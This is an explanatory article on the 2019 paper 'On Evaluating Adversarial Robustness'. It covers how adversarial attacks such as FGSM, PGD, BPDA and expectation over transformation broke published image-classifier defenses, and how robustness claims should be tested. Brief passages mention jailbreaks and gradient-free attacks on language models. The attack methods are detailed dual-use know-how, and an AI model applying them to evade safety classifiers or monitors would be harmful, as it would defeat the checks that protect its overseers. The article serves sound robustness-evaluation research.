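# "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness": how to test a claim that a model resists attack

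## Why did defenses against adversarial examples keep failing after publication?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In the usual illustration, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version, often with high confidence. Two research groups described the effect in 2013. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defenses, which are changes to a model or its surroundings meant to make such inputs harder to find. Other researchers have broken a large share of these defenses, often within months.

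*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, February 2019) explains how to test a defense properly. It cites seventeen earlier papers that re-examined published defenses and found the original evaluations wrong or incomplete. Most of those evaluations went wrong in how they used attacks.

### How the attacks work

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input under a stated measure of distance. The most common measure for images is the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any single value. An ordinary image file stores each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker change all of these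 values at once, each by up to 8 in either direction. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget.

At first, researchers were puzzled that such small changes were enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, increases the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. Larger images have a larger n, while ε stays fixed. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the attacker can make 3,072 small changes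 that all increase the sum. Neural networks are not linear like this model, but designers make them behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train.

From this reasoning came the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network depends on a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and on the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which it rises fastest. In training, the gradient tells an engineer how to adjust the model's parameters. The attacker computes it for the pixels instead, keeps only its sign for each value, and takes a single step of size ε:

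x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. With an ε of 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, this one step made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of the test set.

A single step uses only the gradient at the starting point, though the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step exceeds the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

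Both methods need the model's gradient, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An attacker without the gradient can also try a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples on a different model and using them on the target. This often works because models with different designs and training data tend to make mistakes on the same altered inputs.

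Attack methods also supply the material for a defense. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change δ within the budget. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. The resulting robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large budgets, the networks learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

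### Gradients that lead nowhere

Carlini and colleagues attribute the apparent success of weak adversarial training against FGSM to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Around a given image, the gradient points in the wrong direction, so an attack like FGSM that takes a single step along it fails. An attack that takes more steps, or one that doesn't use gradients, still finds adversarial examples.

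In February 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, had just accepted thirteen papers on defenses. Nine of them claimed that their defenses withstood white-box attack, and supported the claim with experiments but no mathematical proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine defenses under each paper's own threat model, meaning its assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially before the conference opened.

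They had first reproduced the original figures with the original, weaker attacks, and they showed their results to the defenses' authors. The count is a little harsh because one of the six, a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, came from authors who had used it to study adversarial examples and did not intend it as a defense.

Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds, each with its own remedy. Shattered gradients arise when a defense includes a step with no usable slope. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The graph of this encoding is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the slope has no direction to move in. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense on the forward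 pass, which computes the model's output. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the staircase with a ramp, a smooth function of roughly the same shape. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but it is good enough over many steps.

Sometimes the substitute can be trivial. JPEG compression returns an image very close to its input, so the attacker can treat compression as doing nothing on the backward pass. Guo and three co-authors had proposed a set of such image transformations, some of them random, and reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. BPDA, combined with averaging over the random choices, reduced that accuracy to 0%.

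Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resized each incoming image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. If an attacker optimizes an image for one pattern, the defense will probably apply a different one. Combined with adversarial training, the method came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defense competition.

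Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the randomness in their defense. Their attack optimized against 21 fixed patterns at once and reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, to no lower than 32.8%. They wrote that attacking all the patterns was "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues didn't need to do so. They sampled random patterns during the attack and followed the average gradient, a technique called expectation over transformation. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

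The problem was already visible in the original results. The strongest iterative attack that Xie and colleagues ran cut accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns it optimized against, but only to 62.9% on fresh random ones. The gap arose because the attack had overfitted to its sample of patterns, but Xie and colleagues took it as evidence that the defense worked.

Vanishing or exploding gradients appear when a defense runs a long computation before classifying the input. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two of the ICLR defenses, both used a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) to replace the input with a similar but more typical image. Finding that image takes many steps, and the gradient through all of them is a product of many factors, which tends to become extremely small or extremely large.

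Reparameterization avoids this problem through a change of variable. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the clean-up step would leave unchanged, and then searches over z. This removes the clean-up step and its bad gradients from the calculation. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the generative model itself, and some of the handwritten digit images it can produce are adversarial examples.

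In practice, Defense-GAN's clean-up is imperfect and changes even images it should leave alone, which made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which lowered accuracy only to 55%, so this was the one defense they broke only partially. BPDA also cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

### What survived

The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed by Mądry's group. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, close to what the group had reported. Cascade adversarial training also matched its claim, but that claim was only 16% accuracy at about half that budget.

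So the best result of that year still left an attacker succeeding more than half the time, and it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. With ordinary training, the network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 95.2% of those images correctly, about eight points more than with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found a similar average drop, 7.6 points, when it compared CIFAR-10 models hardened by adversarial training with ordinary models of the same or a related design.

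Adversarial training has improved a good deal with larger models and more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% robust accuracy on the same test, and its model still ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard. The second-place model kept 75.28% accuracy under the leaderboard's standard attacks, but an attack using BPDA, a technique from 2018, lowered that to 73.10%.

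### Why careful authors were wrong

Defenses kept failing because robust accuracy is hard to measure, even with serious effort. Athalye and colleagues saw such effort in the papers they broke, most of which gave about half their space to evaluation. Ordinary accuracy is an average, so anyone can estimate it by running the model on a few thousand test images. Robust accuracy depends on the worst input the attacker is allowed to use, which researchers usually can't compute exactly for a network of any significant size. Random testing helps little, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion.

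Researchers therefore run an attack and count how many images it makes the model misclassify. Each success proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failure may mean either that the model is robust there or that the attack was weak. A defense that only makes PGD fail can produce the same results as one that removes adversarial examples.

*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) uses a toy cipher to show that stopping a known attack doesn't make a defense secure. Rot-13 shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and anyone can read the message by shifting back. Changing the shift to fourteen stops that attack but leaves the cipher just as weak. By Carlini's count, well over half of the more than 200 defense papers then online already stopped earlier attacks, so another such result added nothing. He asked for an adaptive attack,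 which someone designs against a particular defense after the defender has settled every detail of it.

Few outside researchers re-evaluated published defenses. Carlini and colleagues put the ratio at ten papers proposing defenses for every one that re-evaluated earlier proposals.

### Where the 2019 paper came from

The study of the ICLR defenses won a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which came with a second speaking slot. Carlini used the slot entirely for advice on evaluation. The slides, which Athalye and colleagues prepared, give the purpose of an evaluation as "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". Carlini then wrote up the advice on his website, and that page grew into the joint paper. The page now opens with a notice that the advice is out of date and a pointer to its successor.

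Nine people wrote the paper: Nicholas Carlini, Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain, Anish Athalye, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry of MIT, and Wieland Brendel and Jonas Rauber of the University of Tübingen. Several had built defenses. Mądry and Tsipras had worked on the adversarial training defense that withstood attacks in 2018, and Kurakin had helped apply an earlier version to ImageNet. Papernot had co-authored defensive distillation, a well-known defense that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM, had also co-authored the thermometer encoding defense. Two of the three people who broke it were his co-authors on this paper.

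Brendel developed the Boundary Attack, which needs only a model's final label. Rauber wrote Foolbox and Papernot wrote CleverHans, both software libraries of ready-made attacks. Xie and colleagues took the attacks for their own evaluation from CleverHans.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" describes itself as a living document, and its source was put on GitHub so that other researchers could revise it. The author list is ordered by contribution to the text and is also described as open to change.

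## What must a robustness claim say, and what kind of attack must it survive?

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" begins with principles, followed by a checklist of common mistakes. Carlini and colleagues first give three common reasons for testing robustness. Some researchers want to stop real attackers, such as a malware author trying to get a malicious file past a detector. Others want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, even if nobody attacks it. Random testing is a poor way to find out, because a tester would need about 700 million trials for an even chance of finding a one-in-a-billion fault. An adversary searches for the fault directly, and if a strong adversary can't trigger it, it probably won't occur by chance either.

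The remaining reason is to compare models with people. Image classifiers are nearly as accurate as humans on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can often reduce them to random guessing with changes that would not mislead a person. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people make decisions differently.

A test's purpose affects its design. A test of a spam filter whose parameters spammers can't access will look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

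### The threat model

The claim "this classifier is robust" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the attacker. If it covers every conceivable attacker, a critic can refute it by replacing the whole image or changing the network's stored parameters. If it leaves the attacker undefined, the defender can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense because a scientific claim needs some experiment that could contradict it.

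A threat model covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to cause any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the attacker often gains only when the detector accepts a malicious program, not when it rejects a harmless one.

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities by requiring D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, D a measure of distance and ε the perturbation budget. They assume that such a small change does not affect the image's true class, so the model's answer should not change. The right D depends on the data. If the inputs are yes-or-no features, it makes more sense to limit how many the attacker flips (the ℓ0 distance) than how far each one moves.

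Once the limit is fixed, robustness becomes a quantity. One common definition is the expected worst-case loss within the budget, the same quantity that adversarial training tries to reduce:

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f(x′) is the model's output, y is the correct label, and L is the loss. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the error rate under attack, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that rate.

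The other definition has no budget. It is the mean smallest distance to an adversarial example:

average over (x, y) of [ min over x′ in A(x, y) of D(x, x′) ]

A(x, y) is the set of inputs that count as adversarial examples for x. It contains every input the model labels as something other than y or, for a targeted attack, every input it labels as the attacker's chosen class.

The two measures can give different impressions of the same model. Suppose the nearest adversarial examples for three images lie at distances of 2/255, 6/255 and 20/255. At a budget of 8/255, the attacker succeeds on two of the three, so robust accuracy is 33%. The mean smallest distance is 9.3/255, which exceeds the budget only because the third image is much harder to attack. Some researchers report the median instead, which here is 6/255.

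Both definitions need a limit that someone can write down, and for language models there often isn't one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer prohibits. The developer doesn't want that content whatever the prompt, so there is no original input from which to measure a distance.

### Do small perturbations match real threats?

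Researchers had objected to the ε limit before the 2019 paper appeared. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to changes nobody would notice. They found none, although more than fifty defense papers had used such a limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing get past copyright detectors by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers put up with the visible changes.

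Gilmer and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained network of Mądry's group on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defense at its stated ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six tries.

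An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Defenses that lower accuracy on ordinary images, such as adversarial training, make this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, an author of both papers, disagreed with his 2018 co-authors on this last point in a separate passage. He argued that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more for security than how many errors exist. FGSM images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker can produce one at will. Goodfellow proposed to settle the trade-off by estimating how often attackers will be present. In the comparison he cited, one defended model was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

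Carlini and colleagues concede much of the objection, calling the ℓp threat model (the family of distance limits that includes ℓ0 and ℓ∞) "highly limited" and citing Gilmer's paper. They argue that robustness to small perturbations is a necessary condition, because a model that lacks it will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, who can still make small changes. Failing a test with a perturbation budget therefore rules a defense out, but passing is no evidence that a deployed system is secure. The argument is also weaker for malware, where a small change to the features a detector reads may not correspond to any working program. Rando and colleagues, whose paper Carlini co-wrote, still regard the small-perturbation test as necessary but not sufficient, and consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved.

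### What the attacker may know

Carlini and colleagues base their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Modern encryption algorithms are public, and users keep only the key secret. Likewise, a defender shouldn't count on hiding the defense algorithm, even under a black-box threat model.

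A defender may still keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn fresh for each input qualifies, provided the attacker knows its distribution. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output does not qualify, because an attacker who knows what an output would have been without the vector can subtract that from the observed output to recover the vector.

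A secret that meets these conditions is legitimate, but the defense can still fail. Xie and colleagues resized each image at random, with fresh randomness each time, and attackers broke the defense by averaging over the possible draws.

### What counts as a break

Critics have to respect the threat model too. Suppose a defender claims robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. A critic who finds adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 may have shown that the defense has little practical use, and Carlini and colleagues welcome such work. But the attack doesn't break the defense, because the defender never claimed to stop it. For the same reason, the background attack on the MNIST network did not refute its original claim.

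The rule limits how an attacker may change the input, but not how much computation the attacker may use to find a change that works. Carlini wrote in his 2018 advice that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

### Why old attacks prove little

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender claims that no attack within the threat model works, including attacks not yet invented. A single successful attack refutes the claim. A failed attack supports it only to the extent that the attack was a serious attempt to break this particular defense, and existing attacks often aren't, because their designers tuned them on earlier models.

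A defender can keep beating old attacks for a long time without making progress, as the rot-13 cipher from Carlini's 2018 page illustrates. After changing the shift from thirteen to fourteen, the defender can try the rest of the 26 shifts, and then the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways of substituting letters for one another. Each change stops the previous attack, but none makes the cipher secure.

To build an adaptive attack, the evaluator first asks why existing attacks fail on the new defense, and may then change the loss function, retune the attack's settings or design a new attack. Carlini and colleagues want the defense's own designers to do this, and they quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". Attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how they were run, and designers who hope an attack will fail have little reason to look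 for one.

According to "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", there is no justification for testing only against an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defenses failed even against it. They later regretted not making this explicit and asked researchers to stop citing their paper in support of such tests.

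Defense designers have not always used "adaptive" in this sense. The designers of Sabre, a defense accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, wrote that it was virtually as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. Carlini (2024) reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that they had run no adaptive attack. They meant that AutoAttack, a ready-made attack method, succeeded no more often than PGD. They also told him that Sabre was meant to resist only the attacks considered in their paper, a standard under which no new attack could count against the defense.

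### Must the attacker be infinitely thorough?

Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends whatever time the best possible attack requires. Real attackers seldom seem that thorough. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages imitating popular sites as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used tricks that need no knowledge of machine learning, such as restyling the imitated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping the logo (20).

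Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model should include the resources each side uses, including human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two used the fewest queries, 320, but finished on day 42. A contestant working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries.

The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper overstates their evidence. They admit that a finished page doesn't show how its maker designed it, and when they presented the paper in February 2023, they answered their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample also came only from pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it would have excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

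Later papers have also questioned whether defenses are worth their drawbacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defenses against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the system isn't built to take their queries. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, find that many threats are too unlikely, or too easy to handle by other means, to justify a robust model, though some cases do need one.

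One reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search, trying random changes and keeping the best. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches on language models. In 100 steps, a search without gradients succeeded 88.0% of the time, while the same search with gradients succeeded 42.7% of the time. Both searches had white-box access, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker without that access, but it shows that an attack can be strong without gradients.

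Another reply is that the test is meant to measure the strength of the defense, not the attacker's limits. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the attacker ample computing power.

Carlini and colleagues disagree with Apruzzese and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper distinguished between defenses that hold up when attackers can only send queries and defenses that work only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. The reviewer accepted the first threat model and called the second unreasonable. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that the point was legitimate. They objected only to rejecting papers because the assumed attacker lacks perfect knowledge. Carlini and colleagues also allow black-box threat models.

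The remaining dispute is mostly about which defenses are worth buying. A company can reasonably decide that an attack is too unlikely to matter, but it still needs to know whether a defense works before buying it. How hard an attack was to invent is a poor guide to safety once someone has published the code.

### Upper and lower bounds

Even a very thorough attack gives only a one-sided bound on robustness. If it finds an adversarial example, the worst-case loss on that input is at least the loss found, and the distance to the nearest adversarial example is at most the distance found. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, which may be much lower.

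A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. In one approach, a program called a verifier calculates limits on the network's outputs that hold for every input within the budget. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case, no adversarial example exists within the budget, and the model has certified robustness on that input. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 test images and a verifier certifies 25. Robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 25% and 60%.

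Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness where they are available but see several limits. Most methods worked only on networks designed for them, and verifying an arbitrary network often took too much computation even when the network was modest in size. The best defenses without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than researchers could prove. A proof also covers only the inputs that someone checked, while a user cares about inputs that haven't arrived yet. A verifier can check each new input as it arrives, but without the correct label it can show only that the model's answer stays the same for nearby inputs, not that the answer is correct.

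### Code and trained models

Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to release their source code and the exact trained models they tested, because even careful evaluators make mistakes. An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail of a defense, so the code serves as the definitive description. Without it, critics have to re-implement the defense before they can test it. In the study of the ICLR 2018 defenses, re-implementation took five times as long as the security evaluation.

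Many researchers still don't publish their code. Apruzzese and colleagues found no published code for 51% of the 88 papers on attacks and defenses that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They suspect that researchers withhold code partly because they fear criticism.

The Sabre defense shows why the trained model matters as well. Carlini found an error in the published code and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% by changing one line. The designers revised the code, and he broke the new version on a CIFAR-10 model he had trained himself, because they could not supply theirs. They replied that the defense needed a different adjustment for that model. On 27 May 2024 they released a trained model and further code changes, and Carlini broke that version the same day.

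## How can a reader tell a strong defense from a badly run attack?

Carlini had Sabre's code, but most readers of a defense paper have only its tables. These can be enough to expose a bad evaluation, because some results are impossible when the attacks work properly. The checklist in "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" includes many tests for such results. Five come from the study of the ICLR 2018 defenses, where Athalye and colleagues listed the results these tests look for as symptoms of obfuscated gradients.

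### Attacks that ought to win

Many of the tests compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can and more. The attacker with more options should succeed at least as often. If that attacker succeeds less often, the evaluator probably ran the stronger attack badly.

PGD should beat FGSM because many small steps can reach any point that one large step can. If PGD does worse, its search has probably got stuck. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after every step for a single image. The loss should move fairly steadily in the attacker's favour, and if it doesn't, smaller steps may help.

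White-box attacks should likewise beat black-box ones, since an attacker who knows the model's parameters can ignore them and attack as an outsider would. If a gradient-free attack succeeds where PGD fails, the defense is probably masking its gradients. Some gradient-free attacks estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and watching the model's confidence scores. Others, such as Brendel's Boundary Attack, use only the final label. These need many more queries, but a defense is less likely to interfere with them by accident. In 2019 gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomized defenses, so their failure was little evidence that such a defense was strong.

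A transfer attack allows a similar comparison because it does not use the defended model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise building the adversarial examples on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defense. An adversarially trained network is also a good source of these examples.

The crudest test compares a gradient attack with random noise. Gradient attacks should find every weakness that random search finds, so if random noise fools the model on an image where PGD failed, the PGD attack needs improvement. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on about a hundred images. The search starts far from the original image and moves closer each time it finds an adversarial example.

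### Thermometer encoding

The thermometer encoding defense failed one of these comparisons in its own paper. Its staircase encoding blocks ordinary PGD, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that works directly on the encoded rows of ones and zeros. They then used seven steps of this attack for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 0.031, the trained network kept 80% accuracy against the same attack, while a network adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%.

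The paper also reported a transfer attack, using adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network that lacked the encoding. These examples cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, although making them required no access to that network. On at least 13 of every 100 images, the white-box attack failed and the transfer attack succeeded. A white-box attacker can use the same adversarial examples, so the paper's own results showed that true white-box accuracy was no higher than 67%, and that the reported 80% was wrong.

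Athalye and colleagues lowered the figure to 30% with BPDA. That was worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained only against a weak attack. Without adversarial training, the encoding had 50% accuracy under the designers' attack and 0% under BPDA, no better than a network with no defense.

The 2019 checklist also advises against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it. It recommends trying any newly invented attack on models already known to be vulnerable, since it is easy to design an attack that never works on any model.

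### Larger budgets and longer searches

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make any change that a budget of 4/255 permits, so raising the budget can't make a properly run attack less successful. With no limit, the attack should succeed on every image, because it can replace the image with a picture of something else.

Some claims are impossible well before that point. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. The model must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10%. In MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label is less than 9, so a claim of median ℓ2 robustness above 9 isn't credible.

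Readers can't tell a strong defense from a badly run attack by accuracy at a single budget alone. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve of accuracy against budget, extended until accuracy reaches zero. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 40% at 8/255 and then stays at 40% however large the budget becomes. The attack is failing even at budgets where it should always succeed, which makes the 40% at 8/255 doubtful too. The curve takes little extra computation if the attack looks for the smallest successful change to each image, because the evaluator only has to sort those changes by size. PGD works at a fixed budget, so it needs either a separate run for each budget or a binary search on each image.

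A reader can also check whether the attack ran long enough. If it did, doubling the number of steps should barely change the result. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defense needed a million. Black-box attacks often take more than 100,000 queries. The result can also depend on the starting point, and earlier work found at least ten random starts effective.

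### Taking the defense apart

If a defense relies on randomness, the evaluator can fix the random choice and attack the resulting deterministic model. The attack should succeed. If it doesn't, something other than the randomness is stopping it, and the evaluator should resolve that problem before restoring the randomness.

Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defenses broken in 2018, had both kinds of problem. It randomly switches off some of a network's internal units each time it classifies an image, and its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues dealt with the randomness by averaging ten gradients at every step. They also had to repair a numerical fault in which the defense divided by numbers very close to zero, making the gradients explode. Accuracy then fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Holding the random choices constant would have helped separate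 the two problems.

Evaluators can also remove parts of a defense one at a time. Designers often add components that aren't meant to add security, such as ones that recover lost accuracy. If a model with only those components still looks robust, the components are probably interfering with the attack. Removing parts also shows how much each contributes to a combined defense. When Athalye and colleagues added PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network, the combination was no more robust than the network alone.

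### Counting image by image

Evaluators who run several attacks usually report accuracy under each and treat the lowest figure as the result. This can greatly overstate robustness. Suppose an evaluator tries two attacks on 100 images, and each fools the model on 40 of them, so accuracy is 60% under either attack. If both attacks succeed on only 10 of the same images, then at least one succeeds on 70, and the model classifies only 30 correctly under both. An attacker can try both attacks on every image, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

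In symbols, let s(x, a) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The figure to report is

average over x of [ min over a of s(x, a) ]

and the misleading one is

min over a of [ average over x of s(x, a) ]

Per-image accuracy, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, can never exceed the model's accuracy under the single most effective attack. Carlini and colleagues note that the two are often very close in practice. The per-image count still gives each defense a single score, which avoids the common problem of one defense looking better against one attack and a rival looking better against another.

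Running several attacks helps more when the attacks differ. PGD and the older Basic Iterative Method differ mainly in PGD's random starting point, so running both adds little. Running a separate attack toward each wrong class can help more, because raising the model's confidence in a wrong answer is a different search from lowering its confidence in the right one.

### A list with a warning on it

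The first item on the checklist is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues describe the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some useless defenses would pass every item, and note that some of the strongest, including the adversarial training of Mądry's group, did not satisfy them all. That group's evaluation included all five of the 2018 tests, according to Athalye and colleagues, but the 2019 list is much longer.

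Passing these tests is weak evidence that a defense is strong, because most of them check for contradictions between results. If every attack in a paper is weak in the same way, the results may agree and still be wrong. The tests are also based on past mistakes. Carlini and colleagues included each one because they knew of broken evaluations whose flaws it would have revealed.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" expected the common mistakes to change and promised periodic updates to the list, but the changelog in a June 2025 copy of the repository has only two entries, one for the initial version and one, two days later, for an explanation of the author order. Both are dated 2018, evidently a mistake for 2019.

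The text changed slightly more than you would guess from the log. The repository copy has more advice on random restarts than the version of 18 February 2019, recommends plotting the loss as well as the success rate, and corrects the formula for per-image reporting. These changes refine existing advice and add no new kind of flaw. Compiling the source file also updates the checklist's "as of" date automatically, so the list looks current in any new copy.

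### Automatic warnings

A checklist depends on people choosing to use it and judging the results well. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tried to automate part of the work. Carlini was one of the co-authors. Their software monitors a gradient attack and raises a warning in any of six situations:

- The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it.
- The loss changes sharply when the input barely moves.
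- The search found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails.
- The loss was still improving noticeably over the last ten steps.
- The adversarial example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one.
- The attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

Pintor and colleagues tried the warnings on seven defenses, using 100 test images for each, and then repaired the attacks.

| Defense | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack | Main repair |
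|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Use the network's raw scores, which still have a gradient |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Average the gradient over nearby points |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Average the gradient over nearby points |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Take 100 steps, not 10 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector only) | 77% | 1% | Rescale very small gradients and take more steps |
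| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Attack the full defense using BPDA |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Steer the search away from the "reject" answer |

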